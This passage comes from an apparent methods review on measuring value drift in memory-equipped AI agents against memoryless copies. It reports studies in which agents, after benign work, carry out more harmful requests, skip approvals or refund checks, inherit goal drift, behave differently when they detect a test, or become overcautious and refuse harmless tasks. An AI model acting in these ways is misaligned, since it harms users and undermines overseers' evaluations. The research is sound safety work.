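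Testers can use the same method to brief a copy. They keep the messages from managers and suppliers and replace everything the assistant wrote with neutral text of equal length. This gives the copy the facts in their original words and order, without the assistant's reasoning. But other people's messages can reveal what the assistant did, so testers would also have to remove lines such as a supplier's "Thanks for agreeing to two invoices".

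Asking the treated arm to summarize its own notes takes much less work, but the summary may be incomplete. *T1* (2026), a report on training agents for long tasks, describes a campaign in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed because of a mismatch in length settings. The agents kept only a short fragment of their history and repeated finished work, and their average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. A copy briefed with such a fragment would still lack much of the knowledge the brief was meant to supply.

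A complete summary has a worse problem, because the agent that may have drifted writes it. The purchasing assistant wrote "Split large orders to avoid delays" when summarizing two accurate notes. If testers want a model to write the brief, they should have a fresh copy write it from the original emails and records.

### Memories that have no bearing on the task

Sorting facts from priorities is hard because the assistant's notes are relevant to its work. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* avoids this difficulty by using memories that should make no difference to the task. Each of its 105 scenarios combines a professional task with five or six memories about the user's private life. In one, the agent has to merge a large product catalog, and one of the memories is that the user likes to skim novels. A tool setting lets the agent check the data quickly or thoroughly. Skimming novels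 is no reason to check a catalog less thoroughly, so if the memory moves the agent toward the quick check, the change isn't a good use of knowledge.

The experiment compared biased memories like this one with neutral ones and with no memory. The neutral ones also described everyday life and matched the biased ones in structure, format, length and level of detail. For each model, the researchers calculated a degradation rate, the share of critical settings that moved from their no-memory value to a worse one. Across eight models, the rate was 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories and 0.38 to 0.83 with biased ones. Because the rate counts only changes for the worse, random variation probably raises it for both kinds of memory, and subtracting the neutral rate from the biased rate removes much of this effect.

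The high rates partly reflect how the researchers selected the scenarios. A language model wrote each scenario and revised it over four attempts to cause as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring attempt. They call this a worst-case test. It shows that models are susceptible, including seven not used in the selection, but ordinary notes may rarely contain anything so effective.

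Part of the effect came from shared vocabulary. When the researchers gave each scenario biased memories from a different scenario, which shared no words with the request or the tool's options, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of the original effect and GPT-5.4 kept only 41%. A brief should therefore avoid words that also appear in a probe's options. For example, a remark about a supplier's "express" service could push the copy toward an option named "express".

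Neutral memories help testers measure how much of an effect comes from the form of the notes, but they can't replace a brief because they don't give a copy the facts it lacks. If the testers store the brief as notes in the assistant's usual format and add neutral entries until the copy's memory is as long as the treated arm's, the two differ mainly in the content of their notes.

The testers can choose probes outside purchasing, where the 60 days of purchasing notes have no bearing. For example, they could ask the assistant to set up a travel-booking tool and see whether it switches off approval for expensive trips. The notes might record a late monitor delivery, but that is no reason to switch off travel approval. If the treated arm does so more often than the fresh copy, the testers have good evidence that its priorities have changed. However, such probes can't detect drift that affects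 only purchasing.

### When the brief passes on the drift

A short brief leaves some of the knowledge gap in place, so the testers may mistake the effects of knowledge for drift. A fuller brief closes more of the gap but may also give the copy the material that caused the drift. If the brief contains all the notes, the briefed copy becomes a second treated arm, and the remaining effect is zero however far the assistant has drifted.

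*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a supplied history can have this effect. In a simulated investment fund, standing instructions told the agent to maximize profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to favor the environment. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted toward the environmental goal, while the newer models almost always held to profit. The researchers then gave the newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let them continue for ten steps under the same instructions and the same kind of pressure. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both resisted the pressure from a fresh start, adopted the drift and generally increased it.

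Other models recognized the goal but didn't fully return to it. In a harder version of the test, with a longer history and a planned change of goal, most models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the shares that GPT-4o-mini had bought for the earlier goal. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the trading tests.

A model's own history can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its standing instructions to favor low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

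The effect depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to rank patients by insurance status, only Qwen3-235B showed much lasting drift after taking over a history produced under pressure. Menon and colleagues supplied complete records of another agent's actions, whereas a brief might be one page of facts, so their results apply to briefed copies only by analogy. The analogy is closest when the brief lists what the assistant did.

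Testers could try to avoid the dilemma by giving the copy all the notes and telling it to use only the relevant facts, but such an instruction removes only part of the notes' influence. With a similar instruction in the tool-drift experiment, GPT-5.4's degradation rate with biased memories fell from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above its neutral rate of 0.07.

A better approach is to prepare several briefs, each with more in it than the last, and see where the copy's behavior changes. In this invented example, each row adds to the one above it:

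| What the copy receives | Shortcut rate | Remaining effect |
|---|---|---|
| No brief | 14% | 5 points |
| Facts about suppliers and products | 13% | 6 points |
| The manager's permissions | 16% | 3 points |
| Working methods | 16% | 3 points |
| A list of past orders and how the assistant placed them | 18% | 1 point |
| All the notes | 19% | 0 points |

The permissions raise the rate by 3 points, perhaps because the copy applies the exception for monitors to other goods. The treated arm has the same permission and may make the same mistake, so the testers shouldn't count those points as drift. The list of past orders adds another 2 points. The list is accurate, but it includes orders that the assistant split, which the copy may treat as precedents. If the testers remove the details of how the assistant placed each order and the rate returns to 16%, those details caused the increase.

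The remaining effect in this example ranges from 0 to 6 points, depending on the brief. The testers can't determine the right figure by experiment, because it depends on what the company thinks its assistant should be allowed to learn from experience. If the company accepts permissions from managers but not precedents that the assistant set for itself, the remaining effect is 3 points. The testers should choose the brief before running the probes and publish the results for the other briefs too.

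### Whether a fresh session looks more like a test

The treated arm has two months of notes about real colleagues and orders when it receives the probe. The fresh copy has an empty directory, so it may be more likely to treat the request as a test. If that makes it more careful, it will take fewer shortcuts than it would in ordinary work, and the testers will overestimate the effect of memory. For example, if the fresh copy would take shortcuts 16% of the time in ordinary work and suspicion lowers that to 14%, then 2 of the 5 percentage points in the running example are due to the session looking like a test.

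Results can change when a session looks like a test. *WARP*, a study of web-browsing agents, added an explicit cue that the session was an evaluation. On one benchmark, the cue lowered the success rate of attacks on the agent by 10.9 percentage points. A cue of the same length that didn't mention evaluation had no such effect.

Real history seems to make a session look more like ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own work came from real use or from an evaluation. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The researchers also replayed the beginnings of real conversations and had the model rewrite the next reply. On three measures of awareness of being tested, these replays scored within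 a factor of 2.6 of real use. However, the replays included a real user's request as well as real history. The judge's reasoning mainly cited the format of the request, such as exam-style questions, and an artificial probe has the same format in both arms, with or without notes.

Adding text to a test scenario doesn't necessarily make it look realistic. *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs*, a 2025 study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found that editing scenarios made them only modestly more realistic to the model. The cues that reveal a test also vary with model size. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked small models to explain why a prompt looked like a test. Models with fewer than 5 billion weights relied on format and artificial details in more than 90% of cases. Near 12 billion, about 35% of the explanations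 instead involved recognizing a known benchmark or reasoning about the purpose of the request. A larger model might therefore notice that an agent supposedly at work for two months has no notes, although this would be normal for a newly installed assistant.

A model may recognize a test from the task itself. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that a model can reasonably suspect a test when it faces a high-stakes task that it would rarely meet in real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found the same problem when they gave an automated tester real instructions, tools and code to build its scenarios from. A judge model tried to tell each test from a real coding session. On tests of whether a model cheats at programming tasks, the judge mistook the test for the real session in 32.8%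 of pairs, up from 4.6% without the real material. On a scenario about resisting shutdown, the real material raised the figure only from 15.0% to 19.3%, even after the researchers had rewritten the scenario to be more realistic. A probe about monitors is an ordinary request, so realistic surroundings should do more to disguise it than they did for the shutdown scenario.

Greater realism did not significantly change how often the model cheated. The fresh copy may therefore be more suspicious than the treated arm without behaving differently, so testers have to measure both suspicion and behavior.

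The opposite bias is also possible, because an agent in the treated arm could be more suspicious of being tested than the fresh copy if its notes record earlier probes. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), a model played several characters, and each answered a series of test questions in one long conversation. The characters remarked more and more on being tested as the questions accumulated, though the evidence is thin because each question ran only once per character. Running each probe in a new session on a read-only snapshot keeps earlier probes out of the agent's notes and context.

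Testers can check for the problem by adding an arm in which a fresh copy gets neutral notes about an ordinary office. A judge then compares transcripts from each arm with transcripts of real orders, as in the coding experiment. If the judge finds the transcripts with neutral notes more realistic than the fresh copy's, but both copies take the shortcut equally often, the empty memory probably isn't lowering the fresh copy's rate. If the neutral notes raise the rate from 14% to 16%, the testers should use 16% as the reference for this comparison.

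## What published comparisons with a memoryless copy show

Several research groups have compared a model that has memory with the same model without it. None of their experiments followed an agent through months of real work, but they give some evidence of whether memory changes what a model permits. Five questions help in judging each one:

1. Did the researchers pin the weights?
2. Did they run both arms at the same time?
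3. Did they repeat the reference arm to measure its noise?
4. Did both arms have the same task knowledge?
5. Did the study cover several memory histories?

### Harmful requests after harmless work

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether ordinary programming work makes an agent more willing to write harmful code. They used the open-weights model Qwen3-Coder-480B in a system that turns past attempts at a task into written strategies. The agent worked on real software bugs for three rounds. They tested the model on requests for malicious code from the RedCode-Gen benchmark, with and without the strategies in its context.

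Without the strategies, the model refused 99.4% of the requests and carried out 0.6%. With them, it refused 54.4% and carried out 20.6%. The other 25% were presumably failed attempts, so the model's willingness to comply increased more than the harm it did.

These percentages are consistent with a set of 160 requests, which would give the 45-point fall in refusals a standard error of about 4 points, so chance can't explain it. A gap in task knowledge probably doesn't explain it either, because knowing how to fix bugs is no reason to write malware. But the strategies also made the context longer, and the experiment had no arm with neutral text of the same length to test whether length alone caused the fall.

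*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with memoryless copies. It tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several sizes of Qwen3. The agents saved lessons from harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household, then received harmful requests with the three most relevant lessons in the context. In one experiment, the memory was complete before testing began. The agents with memory carried out a larger share of harmful requests than the memoryless copies in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark, by 2 to 14 percentage points.

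In a second experiment, the agents kept adding lessons as they worked. For five of the models, the researchers also replaced the lessons with an equal length of extra description in the standing instructions. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that these five models carried out.

| Benchmark | No memory | With lessons | Longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserART (web tasks) | 41.2% | 53.4% | 42.6% |
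| SafeAgentBench (household tasks) | 23.3% | 29.9% | 22.7% |

Length therefore explains little of the rise. The longer instructions moved individual models by between −3.3 and +3.0 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Nine of the ten rises with lessons were larger than that, at 5 to 16 points. The tenth, a 2.6-point rise for Qwen3-235B on household tasks, could be chance.

Zhao and colleagues probably reused one set of memoryless answers as the reference arm in both experiments, which weakens the comparison. For these five models, the scores without memory are identical to the first decimal in both experiments, although one used temperature 0.1 and the other 0.7. Independent runs would almost never match in all ten comparisons. If so, at least one experiment used a stored baseline, possibly collected at a different temperature from the treated arm. The longer instructions produced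 similar scores, which makes it less likely that the reuse created the effect.

Part of the rise came from the agent becoming more capable. The researchers read the cases where memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one and classified the main cause of each. On household tasks, 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, occurred mainly because lessons in memory fixed formatting problems that had kept the agent from producing usable output. On BrowserART the share was 0% to 17%. In these cases the memoryless copy was less capable, not more careful, and a briefed copy that knew the right format would probably have caused the same harm.

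In the other cases, the lessons encouraged the agent to act. Some described steps that are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting something in a house. Others were general routines, such as opening a container and placing an object in it. The agents had learned how to finish tasks but not when to decline them. With GPT-4o, retrieving more lessons at a time raised the rate of unsafe behavior further, even though each lesson was harmless.

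Shao and colleagues also tested agents that retrain their weights. Several models with 7 to 70 billion weights had trained on tasks or data they generated, and all became less safe. In two 200-step training runs, safety declined gradually. After training, an agent that operates a computer began to carry out harmful instructions it had previously refused and click on phishing links it had previously avoided. These tests used different models and benchmarks from the memory tests, so they don't show whether training does more damage than memory or how the two interact.

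Safety can also fall when neither the weights nor the memory changes. In another test, software searched for the workflow that made Qwen2.5-72B best at coding. The workflow it found generated three solutions and combined or selected from them, tending to favor the most detailed one. Refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. A drift study therefore has to use the same workflow for the agent and its memoryless copy.

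### Memories that recommend a shortcut

Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases for sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each had a record of past actions and the feedback they received, followed by a new request. In one medical case, the agent had a record of success with reassurance and deep breathing, and it offered the same advice to a user who had been shot. Across the seven models tested, an average of 71.8% of replies were unsafe when the models had these records, and none were unsafe when they didn't.

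Zero out of 40 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, so the effect of memory is very large. But the researchers wrote the records so that a harmful shortcut would look successful, which makes this a worst-case test like the one in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. Matching the arms' knowledge is also difficult here, because a briefed copy that knew which replies had earned high ratings would have received most of the treatment.

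Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently reduced the average unsafe rate to 51.4%. In the test with malicious code, a similar instruction raised the refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the 99.4% without memory.

The researchers also let one customer-service agent build its own memory over 100 simulated interactions, testing it on ten requests after every ten interactions. Its behavior was stable until interaction 60, when it suddenly got worse. The researchers found in the logs that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. This resembles the purchasing assistant's note about splitting orders, but it happened in a single run, and each test request changes the score by 10 percentage points. To check whether the refund was the cause, the researchers could restart the agent from interaction 50 several times,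 with and without that customer.

In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models memories that mixed correct and misleading entries. One part of the benchmark asks for advice in areas such as health, finance and privacy. Each of its 108 cases has three rounds of related questions, and the model's answers go into memory after each round. For three models, the researchers also asked every question with no memory. The table shows the share of unsafe answers.

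| Model | Round 1: no memory | Round 1: memory | Round 3: no memory | Round 3: memory | Effect of memory, round 1 → round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 50.5% | 85.2% | 66.7% | 89.8% | 35 → 23 points |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 42.6% | 84.2% | 64.8% | 79.6% | 42 → 15 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.3% | 67.0% | 21.2% | 55.0% | 40 → 34 points |

The memory made all three models much less safe, but its effect shrank over the rounds. The scores without memory also changed, which must reflect the questions or chance. From round 1 to round 3, Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate rose by about 5 points with memory and by 16 points without it. Viewed alone, the rise with memory looks like gradual deterioration.

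The researchers also simulated users who praised risky answers and criticized cautious ones. Under this pressure, the effect of memory grew from 39 to 59 points for Gemini but shrank for the two Qwen models, perhaps partly because their unsafe rates with memory were already above 84% and had little room to rise.

These results are better evidence about the effects of false information than about values. A model that recommends coffee for a headache because its notes omit a medical warning may value the user's health as much as before. A briefed copy that received only the correct entries would help separate the effects of false information from a change in values.

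### Reasoning and manner

*DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used short descriptions of the user, such as an age, an occupation or a disability, as memories that should not affect the answers. The 422 questions involved trade-offs with no single right answer, and human annotators checked that a good answer shouldn't depend on who was asking.

The researchers measured changes in reasoning by having a second model assign each step of a reply to one of 11 categories of value. They then aligned the sequences of categories from replies with and without the memory, counted the mismatches, and divided by the length of the longer sequence to get a distance. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to ask a neighbor if her African children were adopted. Without memory, all three steps of the reply fell under cultural respect. With the memory that the user is conventionally attractive,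 all three fell under emotional connection, so the distance was 1. The verdict also changed, from "may have been inappropriate" to "not necessarily wrong."

The study handles noise better than Tallam's pilot because it compares these distances with the distance that arises without memory. It also includes two controls. Meaningless additions, such as filler words and punctuation, raised the distance by 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2% for Qwen3-4B, neither statistically significant. Major life events, such as a bereavement, raised it by 78% and 23%. The effect of the user descriptions fell between those of the two controls. Across four models and ten kinds of description, the rise was about 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations.

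Fang and colleagues did not include a meaningful but trivial sentence as a control, such as one about the color of the user's mug. All ten kinds of description had an effect, so any personal statement might have one. The labels are also uncertain. In the adoption example, both replies describe the question as potentially intrusive, yet every step received a different label. The comparison with ordinary repeats accounts for random labeling errors, but not for errors caused by the wording of personal replies. Each test also injected only one sentence, so the results show how a model reacts to a memory, not how its behavior develops over time.

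*ContextEcho*, the study of long coding sessions, mainly compares those sessions with meaningless filler of the same length. In one part, covering 57 sessions, Ding and colleagues also used an empty context, which is closer to a fresh copy. On a 0-to-3 scale for the usual assistant manner, models scored 0.68 points lower after a real session than in an empty context, but only 0.20 points lower than after filler. If both comparisons cover the same sessions, about 70% of the drop from the empty context also occurred with filler.

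The difference that remains depends on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap between filler and real sessions ranged from −0.12 to +0.17 points across five judge models, so some judges found slightly more of the usual manner after real work. Combining a Claude judge and a GPT judge gave a gap of 0.025 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. But under every judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 changed more than Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

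Repeated runs also changed some results. DeepSeek V3 appeared to behave 1.00 point more like the usual assistant after the real session with five replies per arm, but 0.44 points less like it with 125. The provider had meanwhile retired its DeepSeek V3 endpoint, so the researchers had to get the same version from another company.

The models mostly changed in manner during these sessions. A model that normally denies having preferences might name Python as its favorite language, but that doesn't show that it would permit anything new. In the comparison of 23 models, every model read a session produced by Claude, so the results don't show how a model's own work would change it.

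### Where memory helped or made no difference

The other part of the *MemEvoBench* benchmark gives agents 83 tasks with tools such as email and web shops, along with memories of earlier tasks, some of which contain unsafe steps. The simple memory that did so much harm on the advice questions had almost no effect here. The table shows the share of unsafe results in rounds 1 and 3 for the two models also tested without memory. A-MEM is a memory system that organizes and links its notes.

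| Model | No memory | Simple memory | A-MEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 78.3% → 89.2% | 77.1% → 89.2% | 60.2% → 72.3% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 77.1% → 88.0% | 78.3% → 84.3% | 59.0% → 74.7% |

Unsafe results became more common in later rounds both with and without memory. Both models were safer with A-MEM than with no memory, by 12 to 20 points across the three rounds. A-MEM may have improved safety by leading the agents to rely more on the correct examples in their memory. Xie and colleagues conclude that the safety risks come from memory rather than from gaps in the model's knowledge. Their results support this for the advice questions but not for the tool tasks.

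Memories of refusals can also limit the increase in unsafe behavior. Zhao and colleagues added memories of 50 harmful tasks to those of harmless work. When the added memories included refusals, unsafe behavior increased much less than with memories of harmless work alone. However, the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they had become too ready to refuse. A company that measured only safety would see an improvement and miss the drop in completed tasks.

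Long coding sessions hardly affected some models. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues measured a gap of 0.01 points for GPT-6, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 1.20 for Claude Opus 5. A result for one model therefore doesn't reliably predict the result for another, even from the same company.

The same researchers found that real sessions could improve an agent's work. They asked three models to continue a coding session and checked whether the details of the next tool call matched what had happened in the original. All three did better with the real session in context than with an equally long session about something else. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gain was 0.32 when the next step belonged to the same kind of task as the preceding text and 0.02 when it didn't. The researchers attribute the gain to retained task knowledge, such as file paths and error messages. When they counted missing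 or unreadable tool calls as failures, the gain was smaller and statistically significant for only one of the three models.

Krishnan compared two customer-support agents that had the same model, instructions and tools, one with persistent memory and one without. On both synthetic tickets and tickets from the Bitext dataset, the agent with memory used tools 3.7 to 4.9 times more efficiently, and the gap widened during the session. Yet a judge that compared pairs of replies preferred the memoryless agent in 74.5% to 80.7% of the comparisons that had a winner. Scoring each reply separately didn't reveal this preference.

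Krishnan attributes the judge's preference to tone, since the agent without memory remained apologetic and eager to please, like a new employee. A less apologetic tone isn't necessarily a change in values, and some companies might welcome it. Tool use may have fallen because the agent remembered policies and didn't need to look them up again, or because it had stopped checking whether customers qualified for refunds. Testers would have to count necessary checks separately to tell these apart.

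*When Does Memory Help?* has a design that could help examine such differences. Its customer-support and IT agents work with no memory, complete transcripts of earlier sessions, or a condensed form such as a summary. The rest of the prompt, the tools and the temperature stay the same. The complete transcripts contain every fact that a summary could, so if the agent with the summary skips more refund checks than the agent with the transcripts, the likely cause is the way the memory was condensed. The study tests whether agents use the right facts, but researchers could add tests of conduct.

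### How the experiments answer the five questions

In the table, "unclear" means that the published description doesn't settle the question.

| Experiment | Weights pinned? | Arms run at the same time? | Reference repeated? | Task knowledge matched? | Several histories? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues: malicious code | Partly: a named open-weights model | Unclear | Unclear | No, but bug-fixing knowledge is no reason to comply | No, one |
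| Shao and colleagues: 40 written cases | Partly: several closed models | Unclear | Unclear | No | Written records only |
| Zhao and colleagues | Partly: smaller models hosted locally | No, the reference was probably reused | No, but a length-matched arm gave similar scores | No, but the researchers counted formatting cases | One per model |
| Xie and colleagues | Partly: includes closed models | Unclear | Unclear | No | Written records only |
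| Fang and colleagues | Partly: three of four models have open weights | Partly: replies without memory came first | Yes | Yes, by choice of irrelevant memories | No, single sentences |
| Ding and colleagues | Partly: names and dates recorded | Yes, within the same collection periods | Yes, in the 57-session study | Partly: unrelated sessions as a control | Yes, 57 sessions |
| Krishnan | Unclear | Unclear, though sessions were paired | Unclear | No | Three paired sessions |

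No finding holds up on all five questions. The 57-session study comes closest, but the absolute size of its effect depends on the judge, and it measures manner more than values. The study of user descriptions handles noise and task knowledge well, so it is good evidence that irrelevant memories can alter a model's stated reasoning. It can't show a lasting change, though, because it doesn't include any history.

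The best-supported result about what agents permit is that harmless work can make them more willing to carry out harmful requests. Two groups found this with different memory systems, and the email agents of Al-Tawaha and colleagues also became less safe as ordinary messages accumulated. A hidden update by a provider can't explain all of the effect, because Zhao and colleagues also found it in the three smallest Qwen3 models, which they ran on their own hardware. Those models carried out 11 to 14 percentage points more of the harmful web requests with memory than without it. The size of the effect is less certain, because better formatting accounts for some of the new failures and each model had only one history.
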